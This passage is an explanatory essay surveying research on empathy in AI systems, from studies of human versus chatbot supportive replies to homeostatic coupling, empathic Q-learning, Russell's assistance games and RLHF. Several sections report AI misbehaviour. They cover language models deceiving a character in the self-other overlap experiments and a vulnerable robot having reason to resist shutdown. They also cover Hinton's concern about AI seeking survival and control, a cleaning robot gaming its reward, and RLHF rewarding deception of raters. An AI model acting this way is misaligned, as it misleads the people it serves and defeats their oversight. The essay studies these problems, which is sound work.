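The paradox is mild, because a preference of 58% is not far from indifference, and in two of the studies about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. The ratings have a weakness, since people rated only the replies they had chosen, and someone who chose AI in a particular case may have expected to like its reply.

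Still, the preference appeared in all four studies, and in the first three, participants kept favouring the worse-rated deck even after reading many replies from both. They may simply distrust algorithms, as Wenger and colleagues acknowledge. Or they may want a person's attention for its own sake and accept clumsier sentences to get it. The second explanation is plausible, since people sometimes keep badly written letters from friends.

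The results only partly fit Perry's view that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort. Replies that seemed effortful did make people feel more heard, as she would predict. But participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. Wenger and colleagues are unsure how to interpret this. Some participants may have answered as though the machine were a person, and others may not have considered that a long, careful message takes ChatGPT no emotional effort.

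All the human replies in the experiments came from strangers. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says he might accept less skilful empathy from his best friend because the friend knows him. He also says that frequent users of AI did not tend to choose its empathy more often, which counts against the idea that use alone will make people more willing to accept it. Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be worth most when no person is available. This seems right, but the experiments didn't test it, because they never offered participants a choice between a machine and nobody. At two in the morning, when the widow's neighbour is asleep, the fair comparison is between the assistant's reply and no reply at all.

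### Sympathy and practical help

Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Durham ran five studies with 1,233 participants to learn what makes a supportive message work, according to the technology news site Digital Trends. They used replies from people and from ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and at first did not tell participants which were which. The replies concerned everyday situations, such as missing a promotion or coming home to a mess left by housemates.

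Participants found the chatbots more supportive than people when the situation involved anger or fear, and about as supportive when it involved sadness. Telling someone that their feelings were understandable made little difference by itself. Replies helped most when they gave the person something to do, such as a breathing exercise, a next step or a structured way to rethink the problem. The chatbots offered this kind of help more consistently than people did.

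So a good part of what looks like superior empathy may be superior advice. This doesn't undermine the argument of Inzlicht and colleagues, who care about the effect on the recipient, but it does weaken the inference that an AI understood people because they felt better after its replies. A breathing exercise calms many frightened people, and whoever suggests it needs to know only that they are frightened. Sadness may be harder for the chatbots because there is often less a person can do about it, as with the widow's grief for her husband.

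Sarah Walker, one of the Durham researchers, points out that a chatbot can recommend a walk, while a friend can come along and keep helping afterwards. The experiments ended with the message, so they could not measure that kind of help.

### Why a high rating doesn't show that a need was found

Suppose the widow asks for her weekly grocery delivery and the assistant replies, "Of course. Getting to the shop can be a lot, and it makes complete sense to want one less thing to worry about." She would probably rate that reply highly whether her knees hurt, she was avoiding people, or her grandchildren were wearing her out, because it fits all three. But the assistant hasn't found out which is true. If it asked, "Has walking started to hurt?", she might rate it lower for empathy and even find the question nosy, but her answer could lead to a doctor's visit.

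Researchers cannot tell these replies apart with the usual experiment. They write a description that already contains everything important, such as the father who died in his sleep, so the reply has no hidden need to uncover. The exchange also stops after one message. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that GPT-4's replies seemed more understanding partly because they asked for more details, but nobody was there to answer, so the study did not show what GPT-4 would have done with the details.

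Most of this research uses short written exchanges and outside raters. In all fifteen studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the raters judged written text, and none was the patient who had asked the question. In only two did health workers reply to their own patients with access to the patients' records. Outsiders were also the raters in all four experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues and both by Festor and colleagues. Three of the four studies by Wenger and colleagues used imagined situations. Howcroft and colleagues note that patients and clinicians have disagreed about empathy when researchers asked both. A patient also knows what she left out of her question, which an outsider cannot learn from the text.

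Outside observers can still help to judge empathy. Aakriti Kumar, Matthew Groh and their colleagues tested whether models can recognise empathic communication as well as produce it. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that they collected 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Experts, hundreds of untrained online workers and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored the conversations on points such as whether the supporter encouraged the person to say more. The experts and the models each supplied 3,150 ratings, and the untrained workers 2,844. The models' ratings were much closer to the experts' ratings than the untrained workers' were. Where the experts disagreed with one another, the models also disagreed.

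This could be very useful for training therapists or helpline staff. But agreement with experts shows that a model can recognise good technique, and a supporter with excellent technique can still focus on the wrong problem. The supporter might gently explore a man's feelings about his job for half an hour when he is really worried about a lump he has found.

In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked 109 information workers to hold conversations with language models and rate each reply as they went, which produced 695 conversations. People differed a great deal in what they found empathic. A single poor reply substantially lowered a user's rating of the whole conversation, so a good average for single replies may overstate how well a system does in longer use. Users particularly valued replies that showed an understanding of their point of view and fitted their own situation.

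The researchers then had a language model predict the users' ratings on a five-level scale. It predicted the right level a little under half the time, and its rankings correlated with the users' at 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. That is better than guessing but far from accurate. Suh and colleagues found that the model fell short partly because users brought expectations to the conversation that they never typed.

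Even a user's own rating is limited evidence of what they need. The widow can report whether she felt understood, but if she hasn't admitted to herself that she is avoiding people, she may give full marks to an assistant that made avoiding them easier. In a fairer test, researchers would independently establish a user's need, let the user and the assistant talk for as long as they liked, and then check whether the assistant had found the need and whether the user was better off a month later. Warmth might well help the assistant pass, because people who feel safe say more, but it would still have to ask the widow about her knees and adapt to her answer.

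## The case for building empathy into how a machine works

Some researchers care more about what would stop a machine from hurting someone than about how its replies sound. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, tells Crable in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that a system flexible enough to be useful in ways its makers didn't anticipate can also do harm they didn't anticipate, and that nobody can write a rule against every such harm.

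Crable gives the example of a program that schedules operations and starts putting patients with better insurance ahead of sicker ones. The hospital could forbid this once somebody noticed. But if the program already counted patients' pain against a schedule in its calculations, that would have weighed against this ordering before anyone thought of the rule. Training the program to write kinder letters to the patients at the back of the queue would not add their pain to those calculations.

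### Making an agent vulnerable

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on reading emotions and performing sympathy. They think this encourages sociopathic behaviour, since a machine can do both without caring what happens to anyone. They propose to start by giving the machine something to lose.

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, two of the paper's ten authors, had outlined how to do this in 2019. Designers choose internal variables, such as battery charge, to represent the machine's health, and the machine acts to keep them within a safe range, much as a body regulates its temperature. The machine learns what threatens that balance. It must then behave, as Damasio tells Crable, "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

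That was only a proposal, but *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested a simple version in simulation. Its set-up comes from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a partner that has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping at each step unless the agent gets food, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food.

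The possessor has a "drive", a number that measures how far it is from its healthy state, and it earns reward when its drive falls. High energy gives a drive of about 0.05 and low energy about 3. In some versions, Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Suppose the possessor has high energy and the partner has low energy. Without the added term, the possessor eats the food, because eating leaves its drive at 0.05, while passing the food would leave it at about 0.35 on average, since its energy may drop. With the added term, the possessor passes the food, because passing lowers its drive to about 0.37, while eating would leave it at about 1.55, since the partner would still be hungry.

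The simulations matched this arithmetic. A possessor that pursued only its own balance rarely shared. Letting it see the partner's energy level, which Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy, made almost no difference. When they coupled the drives, the possessor shared and both agents stayed alive for long periods. If a possessor with coupled drives couldn't see the partner's state, it passed far more food than necessary, while one that could see it learned to pass food when the partner needed it. Coupling was also needed in two larger environments, including one where an injured agent could not move until the other fed it.

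Information alone unsurprisingly produced no help, because nothing in the possessor's goal gave it a reason to use the information. The result clearly shows that understanding a need is different from being moved by it. But the formula doesn't settle what kind of empathy the coupling represents. Yoshida and Man call it affective empathy, yet adding half of somebody's distress to an agent's costs also simply gives it the goal of relieving that distress. And the possessor that couldn't see its partner couldn't tell whose distress it was reducing, which makes its state closer to emotional contagion.

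Vulnerability also has drawbacks. If both agents are hungry, a possessor with this formula feeds itself, because its own hunger counts twice as much as its partner's. A care robot built this way might recharge while a patient waited on the floor. It would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Designers could raise the weight on the other person, but then it becomes less clear why the machine needs a stake in its own survival.

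*Preventing antisocial robots* calls vulnerable, fully empathic AI "necessary" to prevent sociopathic robots, and *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) uses the coupling result to argue that care depends on having a body that can fail. But the second paper also describes an agent that tries to keep as many future actions open as possible. When its designers included a pet's states in its representation of the world, the agent gave up some of its freedom so that the pet could move about more, even though no distress passed between them. A stake in one's own survival may be a good basis for helping behaviour, but there seem to be others.

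### Imagining oneself in the other's place

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had earlier tried something closer to perspective taking. In Q-learning, a program learns a value for each action in each situation. This value is the total reward the program can expect if it takes that action and then acts well, with later rewards counting for less. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to estimate these values.

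Bussmann and colleagues added a second network. After each move, the program imagines that it and the other agent have swapped places, and uses its own values to estimate how good the other's position would be for itself. It then trains the second network towards a weighted sum:

empathic value = β × own value + (1 − β) × value of being in the other's place

Here β, which the designers call selfishness, is a number they set between 0 and 1. At 1 the program ignores the other agent, and at 0 it considers only its estimate of the other agent's reward.

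Suppose a cleaning robot can drive straight through a sleeping cat or go round it. Driving through is worth 10 to the robot and going round is worth 9, because it takes longer. When the robot imagines being the cat, driving through is worth 0 and going round is worth 8. A fully selfish robot (β = 1) drives through. With β at 0.5, driving through scores 5 and going round scores 8.5, so the robot goes round. It does so unless β is above about 0.89.

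The researchers ran two experiments in small grid worlds. In one, a robot earned a point for every step it survived and shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. Either could harm the other in a collision. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which helped them survive because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. In the other experiment, a robot and a simulated human collected batteries, and each extra battery was worth less than the last. Their rewards were most equal when β was 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot collected fewer batteries than the human.

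A standard program with a large penalty for harming the cat could also learn to avoid it, so empathy offers no special advantage where designers foresee the harm. The hope is that a robot that has learned to fear falls would keep a child away from the stairs even if nobody had listed stairs as a hazard, but these experiments didn't test that. Bussmann and colleagues also built the swap by hand and gave the robot information about the cat's surroundings even when the cat was out of sight, which a real robot wouldn't have.

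### When the other person is different

An agent that judges others by its own rewards will misjudge people who are unlike it. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat won't, and two people can disagree about whether the same food is delicious or disgusting.

This could be serious for the widow who asks for a weekly grocery delivery. Suppose her assistant was trained to finish tasks in as few steps as possible. If it imagines itself in her place, it sees the walk to the shop as wasted effort and the delivery as an obvious improvement. That happens to be right if she is just busy. But the assistant would make the same booking if her knees hurt or if she has been avoiding people, and in the last case it would count the end of her outings as a benefit to her.

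Making the assistant less selfish makes this worse. Its mistaken idea of her interests has little influence on its decision when β is 0.9, but dominates it when β is 0.1. An indifferent assistant might only book the delivery, while a devoted one might also cancel her other errands.

The objection is weaker for harms that most bodies share. A fall from a roof would hurt almost anyone, and Bussmann and colleagues mainly had physical harm in mind. But a language-model assistant has no body, so physical harm is the kind it is least able to understand by projecting from its own case.

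In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for differences between agents. In their example, someone who loves chocolate but dislikes liquorice can understand another person's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate. Their program learns such translations from the other agent's actions. In one illustration, the program's own agent likes green pellets and the other likes red ones, so a network swaps the colours in the scene. The program then predicts the other agent's move by applying its own agent's values to the altered scene.

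The network is trained to alter the scene so that the program chooses the same action the other agent chose, while otherwise keeping the scene as close to the real one as possible. Walls therefore stay the same, and only the things the two agents value differently change. People can inspect the altered scene to see what the program has assumed.

This is better than assuming that everybody wants the same things, but it works only if behaviour reveals the difference. The other agents in these experiments followed fixed habits and could take the same actions as the learner. The widow's order is the same whatever her reason, so a program that saw only the order couldn't tell which translation to make. It would also need something in its own experience that corresponded to companionship, as chocolate does to liquorice.

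Yoshida and Man's agents face a version of the same problem. In later experiments, the possessor could no longer observe the partner's energy directly. It learned how its own energy levels produced its expressions, then used that to infer the partner's energy from the partner's expression. Yoshida and Man had given both agents the same link between state and expression, but among people, one man may groan over a headache while another says he is fine with a broken wrist.

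People project too. The widow's neighbour might love being alone and assume that she does too. He could find out by asking her, and Bussmann and colleagues suggest something similar for machines, letting the other agent signal when empathy has failed. That would help a great deal, but much of what the assistant knew about her would then come from her signals rather than from imagining itself in her place.

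### Reducing the difference between self and other

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at AE Studio applied a related idea to language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They drew on brain studies which found that people who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more similar brain responses to their own distress and other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less similar ones. They wanted to see whether making a model represent itself and others more similarly would make it less deceptive.

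They gave a model pairs of almost identical prompts. In one, the model itself plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. As a model processes a prompt, its internal units produce numbers called activations. The researchers compared the two sets of activations at a chosen layer and calculated the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

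loss = average of (activation for the self prompt − activation for the Bob prompt)²

For example, a unit that produces 0.9 for the self prompt and 0.5 for the Bob prompt contributes 0.16 to the average. Training adjusted the models to make this average smaller and never rewarded them for an honest answer.

The researchers then tested the models on a story in which the model wants to steal an expensive object and Bob, who wants it too, asks where it is. Pointing him to the room with the cheap object counted as deception. They trained each model five times and tested every version on 250 examples. They also tried two stories that differed more from the training prompts, a treasure hunt and an escape room.

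| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, before and after | Escape room, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 100% → 99.7% | 98.8% → 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 6.6% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 99.6% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |

About an hour of training for all three models produced these large changes, and scores on a general test of ability barely changed. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When the story said that the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always reported Bob's belief correctly, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time.

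However, the training prompts closely resemble the main test. A model asked to recommend a room to itself would presumably choose the one with the valuable object. If training makes it process Bob's question in the same way, it will name the same room to Bob, which could produce honest answers without any concern for him. The story also told the models to keep the object from others, so their apparent honesty may partly be a failure to pursue their assigned goal. Mistral's result on the treasure hunt shows that the change didn't always carry over to a new story.

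The internal measurements are also less clear than the drop in deception. For Gemma, the difference between the self and Bob activations did not fall in the part of the network the researchers first measured. They then found a fall in the attention layers, where a change was most likely because they had applied the loss to the output of an attention layer. A workshop version of the paper gives different figures for Mistral, with deception falling from 95.2% to 15.9%, which suggests that the starting rate may depend on details of the test.

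In a separate experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues used simulated agents that moved around a flat space, one of which had learned to lure another towards a false target. After overlap training, this agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive. The researchers could also distinguish honest agents from deceptive ones almost perfectly by averaging the degree of overlap over enough episodes. This measure could be a useful warning sign of deception even if the training method proved fragile.

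Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests were simple, and they want to try the method on models that hide their intentions over long periods. Independent researchers do not seem to have published a replication. Critics online have focused on two problems.

One problem is that a helper needs to keep its own wants separate from the other person's. If the widow wants groceries, the assistant should not want groceries for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest increasing the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and its user's. But their training loss falls whether the model's representation of itself moves towards its representation of the user or the reverse. In the first case the assistant might come to want what the widow wants, and in the second it would assume that she wants what it wants, which is the projection problem again.

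The other is that further training could undo the overlap. Suppose a reward-learning agent values its own lunch at 10 and, because of the overlap, a stranger's lunch at 2. It watches the stranger eat and receives no reward. Its learning algorithm treats the 2 as an error and lowers it, perhaps to 1 the first time and 0.5 the next, until the agent no longer values the stranger's lunch. People don't usually lose their sympathy for others this way, so something in the brain presumably protects it.

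### Mirror neurons and social instincts

Mirror neurons, which researchers identified in macaques in the early 1990s, fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Wyrick (2025) asked whether small neural networks would develop anything similar without a loss function that forces them to. Wyrick trained networks on "Frog and Toad", a game that encourages cooperation and represents distress as a loss of energy, then used an index to measure whether the same units responded to a player's own distress and to the other player's.

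Shared patterns appeared when the network was a suitable size and the players' outcomes depended on each other. Wyrick suggests that a network with too much capacity can memorise each situation separately, while a smaller one has to reuse what it has learned about its own distress. Unlike in overlap training, the sharing here comes from the network's limited capacity. But the result is small and comes from a game designed to promote cooperation.

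Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks engineers should first work out how human compassion arises. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2026) divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing. The steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions specified by genes. Some of these reactions are social instincts, from which compassion, friendship and a sense of justice develop.

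It is hard to explain how the two parts connect. The steering part must somehow respond to an insult with anger, but a child's cortex learns the concept of being insulted gradually, and the genes don't label the cells that will come to represent it. Byrnes proposes that crude innate detectors, involuntary attention and learning in the amygdala together make the connection. In an earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he suggested that reverse-engineering such instincts could be one route to safe AI.

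This is a hypothesis about the brain, and nobody has built a machine from it. If it is roughly right, it might explain what keeps human sympathy from fading with experience, a question overlap training doesn't address. But Byrnes also traces spite to the same instincts, so engineers would have to copy only some of them and would need to know whether compassion still works without the rest.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

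Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, brought the idea to a much wider audience in August 2025. He told a conference that giving AI models maternal instincts was the best way to stop AI from threatening humanity (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects AI systems to become more intelligent than people and to want to survive and gain control, so he doubts that people can keep them submissive. The only case he can think of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it is a mother with her baby. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025).

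Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically and urged researchers to start looking for a way. He still held the view in December, when Zhao (2025) interviewed him for *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision pioneer who runs the company World Labs, called his view "the wrong way to frame it" at the same August conference, according to zhangxinyue (2025).

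Her doubt is reasonable. A mother decides what her baby eats and when it sleeps because the baby can't, but the widow can decide such things for herself. Maternal care is also partial. Most mothers would put their own child ahead of a stranger's, but an AI system has to deal with millions of people whose interests conflict.

Hinton could reply that he means only a mother's motive, not the whole relationship. A good mother also lets her children grow up, and an AI system could care about people's independence as well as their survival. That is a reasonable goal, but it offers little guidance on how to build the motive. Existing designs have progressed only to sharing food between two simulated agents and telling a burglar the right room.

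### Whether a machine would keep the feelings it was given

A sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own empathy and decide to get rid of it. The essay *Sentience-Based Alignment Strategies* raises the worry that such a system would see its programmed emotions as arbitrary products of its training. Hinton answers that caring AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die.

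His answer is more convincing for some kinds of empathy than for others. A mother who loves her son would refuse a pill that stopped her loving him, because she can see he would be worse off. A nurse worn out by her patients' pain might gladly take a pill that dulled it. Similarly, a system with real concern for people would have a reason to protect that concern, while a system that only shared their distress would have a reason to stop sharing it. Knowing that an emotion came from training needn't make any difference, since people know that evolution gave them love for their children and few want to lose it.

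This makes it risky to rely on coupled distress alone. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, the possessor could relieve its partner's hunger only with food. But an assistant that estimated the widow's distress from her messages could lower that estimate by stopping her from mentioning her grief, or by paying less attention when she did, and this might be easier than helping her. The man who left the office to get away from his colleague's dread also relieved his own distress without helping his colleague.

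### Building sentience on purpose

*Sentience-Based Alignment Strategies* considers going further by making a superintelligent system that consciously feels compassion. In people, moral concern seems to have developed along with emotional experience. If engineers could reproduce that development, they might not have to define human values in advance, and philosophers have never agreed on a definition. A system that knew what suffering was like might also better understand why suffering matters.

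The essay also covers objections to this approach. A conscious system could develop motives that nobody predicted, and it might resent having been made to serve. Nobody knows how to check whether it felt compassion or only imitated it. If it did have feelings, its makers would be responsible for its welfare. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on artificial sentience until 2050. The essay also cites a survey in which 69% of respondents supported a global ban on AI that can suffer.

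A compromise would be to allow pleasant experiences and ban suffering, but according to the essay, this could defeat the purpose. Much human compassion comes from knowing pain, and a system that had never felt any might not be moved by someone else's. It is also unsettled whether concern requires feeling at all. The possessor that fed its partner did so because of a number in a formula, and nothing in the experiment required it to feel hungry. It would make sense to find out how well such designs can work before anyone gives a machine the ability to suffer in order to make it kind.

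## Inferring what people want from behaviour and feedback, without empathy

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks machines could be very helpful to people without sharing any of their feelings. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour, which for Russell includes what people write and say.

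He wants these principles to replace the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. The standard model works for chess, but elsewhere people rarely manage to state everything they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. A robot that treated "clean up dirt" as a clue to what its owner wants would have a reason not to do this.

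### A goal in place of a feeling

Russell's machine would have "no interests of its own" and, he adds in Scientific American, no "innate desire to protect itself". It is nearly the opposite of the vulnerable machine that Man and Damasio want. Yoshida and Man's simulated agent gave its own hunger twice the weight of its partner's, but Russell would give the machine's own welfare no weight. The machine would still keep itself in working order, but only because, as he told 80,000 Hours, a working machine can go on helping people.

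Russell can accept that knowing about a need isn't enough to make an agent help, because his machine has the goal of satisfying people from the start and lacks only information about what they want. His design leaves out affective empathy, keeps much of cognitive empathy, and replaces empathic concern with a programmed goal. Engineers would still need a way to give the machine that goal, which his principles don't provide.

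Inferring what people want without sharing their feelings also avoids a problem that critics raised about overlap training, that a system could take on people's wants as its own. A robot may learn that its owner wants coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!"

Russell points out that people infer each other's purposes all the time, usually without noticing. If you see a man press some buttons at a cash machine and take the notes, you assume he is withdrawing money. If he steps back and does it all again, you start to wonder. Then you notice the film camera and realise that he is acting. You can work this out from knowing what people generally do at cash machines and on film sets, without sharing his feelings. Russell thinks machines could learn much of this from books, including novels, and then refine it for each person. For example, a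 machine might start with a general idea of what people like to eat and then find out that a particular person is vegan.

He also takes a broad view of preferences. People don't want to depend on machines so much that they lose their own abilities, so he thinks a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces. This brings preferences closer to needs, but it also brings back the worry about paternalism, because the machine would put its estimate of what you want in the long run ahead of what you just asked for.

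### Working back from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total score. Ng and Russell (2000) studied the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Given a record of someone's behaviour, the program must find the reward function that the behaviour maximises. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so their methods select one that makes the observed behaviour score much better than the alternatives.

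They assumed that the person always acts in the best possible way. Later researchers usually assume noisy rationality instead, which means that people tend to choose better options but sometimes slip:

probability of choosing A = exp(λ × reward of A) ÷ [sum of exp(λ × reward) over all the options]

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*, so the odds of a choice rise exponentially with its reward. The number λ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and when λ is very large she almost never makes a mistake.

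Suppose the widow who asked for a weekly grocery delivery lets her assistant see where she walks. The assistant is considering two equally likely explanations for her request: walking hurts, or she is avoiding people. On a free afternoon, she can take a long, quiet path by the canal or a short route through a crowded market. If walking hurts, the canal is worth 0 to her and the market 1. If she is avoiding people, the canal is worth 2 and the market 0.

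With λ = 1, the formula gives a 27% chance that she takes the canal path if walking hurts, and an 88% chance if she is avoiding people. So when she takes it, the assistant raises the probability that she is avoiding people from 50% to 77%. If she takes it again the next day, the probability rises to 91%. If she goes to the market on the third day, it falls to 64%.

By then, an assistant that assumed she was perfectly rational would have no explanation left, because the canal walks would have ruled out sore knees and the trip to the market would have ruled out avoidance. Allowing for mistakes lets the assistant learn from people who aren't perfectly consistent, but it can only choose among the explanations it has considered. If she walks by the canal because her husband used to fish there, and that isn't one of them, the assistant will become increasingly confident in a wrong explanation.

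The assumed value of λ matters too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot learning from demonstrations under different values of λ and measured regret, the reward lost because the robot lacked the true reward function. Regret was lowest at a middle value. A robot learns nothing from watching behaviour it assumes is random, and if it assumes the behaviour is perfect, it can't distinguish between reward functions that have the same best path, even if they differ in every other way.

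A machine can sometimes do a task well without finding the person's real reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm could perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even if it never recovered that function. This is encouraging for a robot that has to repeat what it has watched, but less so for the widow's assistant, which has to decide what to do about a change in her habits.

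### Learning from comparisons

People often recognise what they want even when they can't demonstrate it. Most people couldn't show a robot how to do a backflip, particularly a robot with a different kind of body, but they could say which of two attempts was better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a method on this ability. It has three parts, which run at the same time:

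1. A program acts in a simulated world and learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. People watch pairs of short clips of its behaviour and say which they prefer.
3. A second program, the reward model, adjusts its predicted rewards to fit those choices.

The third part relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952:

probability of preferring A to B = exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

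This is the noisy-rationality formula for two options, with λ set to 1. Only the difference between the rewards affects the prediction. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the formula gives 2.718 ÷ (2.718 + 1), so it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

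After each comparison, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If it gave A a 73% chance and the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31. Training changes the predicted rewards to reduce the total penalty. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired rater can press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. As a result, the model never predicts a preference with more than 95% confidence.

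The method needed little human effort. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds to compare a pair. The program learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks that the researchers tried from between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. On some tasks, the program learned better from people's comparisons than from the task's real reward, perhaps because people gave it credit for getting closer to success. The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons during training, because otherwise the program could exploit mistakes in the reward model.

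Developers use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with written answers in place of video clips. If 73% of raters prefer a reply that warmly confirms the widow's delivery to one that asks about her knees, the reward model learns to score the warm reply about 1 point higher. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, so the language model becomes more likely to confirm the delivery and less likely to ask about her knees.

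The fitted reward doesn't record why the raters preferred one reply. A related criticism in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) is that training a model to produce single replies that score well discourages it from asking clarifying questions, because their benefits appear only later in the conversation. The paper adds that raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful answers, so the training rewards deception. Both problems come from what developers ask raters to judge. The Bradley-Terry formula would work just as well if raters compared whole conversations whose outcomes they knew.

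### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Demonstrations and comparisons provide different kinds of information. A demonstration shows a whole course of action, but mostly reveals what the person likes best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot learning about a map with two areas of high reward. An expert who just does the task goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns where the highest reward is, "but little else".

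Suppose the assistant has records of the widow's shopping for the past two years. They show most of what she likes to eat, including the fish she buys every Tuesday. But if the shop always had fish, the assistant can't tell from them whether she would rather have chicken or nothing when the fish runs out. Asking her to compare the two would settle that. But each comparison has only two possible answers, so it would take a great many to work out her whole shopping list from comparisons alone. It therefore makes sense to start with demonstrations, such as these records, and use comparisons to fill in what they leave unclear.

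According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues trained a program on human demonstrations in 2018, then had people compare clips of its behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues had done. They also added comparisons between the demonstrations and the program's own attempts, assuming that people would always prefer the demonstrations. This assumption is reasonable early in training, but if the program becomes better than the demonstrators, the reward model will wrongly score its attempts below theirs.

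### Assistance games

In both methods, the person supplies information and the machine uses it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this left out a lot of what happens when people teach. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher for a robot that is watching. She would teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare coffee. The robot should also be able to ask what a button does.

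They therefore defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. The person knows these preferences, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. Because both get the same reward, the machine benefits from learning the preferences and the person benefits from teaching them, without a separate reward for either activity.

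In one of their examples, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. But if she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can conclude that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

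A robot would misread her if it took her choice as a plain record of what she liked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that people sometimes do better by departing from the behaviour that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the person has an incentive to act informatively because this makes the robot more helpful.

The machine's uncertainty also gives it a reason to ask. Suppose the widow has ordered one grocery delivery, and her assistant is deciding whether to set up a weekly one. It estimates a 60% chance that she wants this. Setting it up would leave her 10 points better off if she does and 10 points worse off if she doesn't. Asking her would be a small nuisance that leaves her 1 point worse off.

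- If the assistant sets up the delivery without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it does nothing, the value is 0.
- If it asks, and sets up the delivery only if she says yes, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

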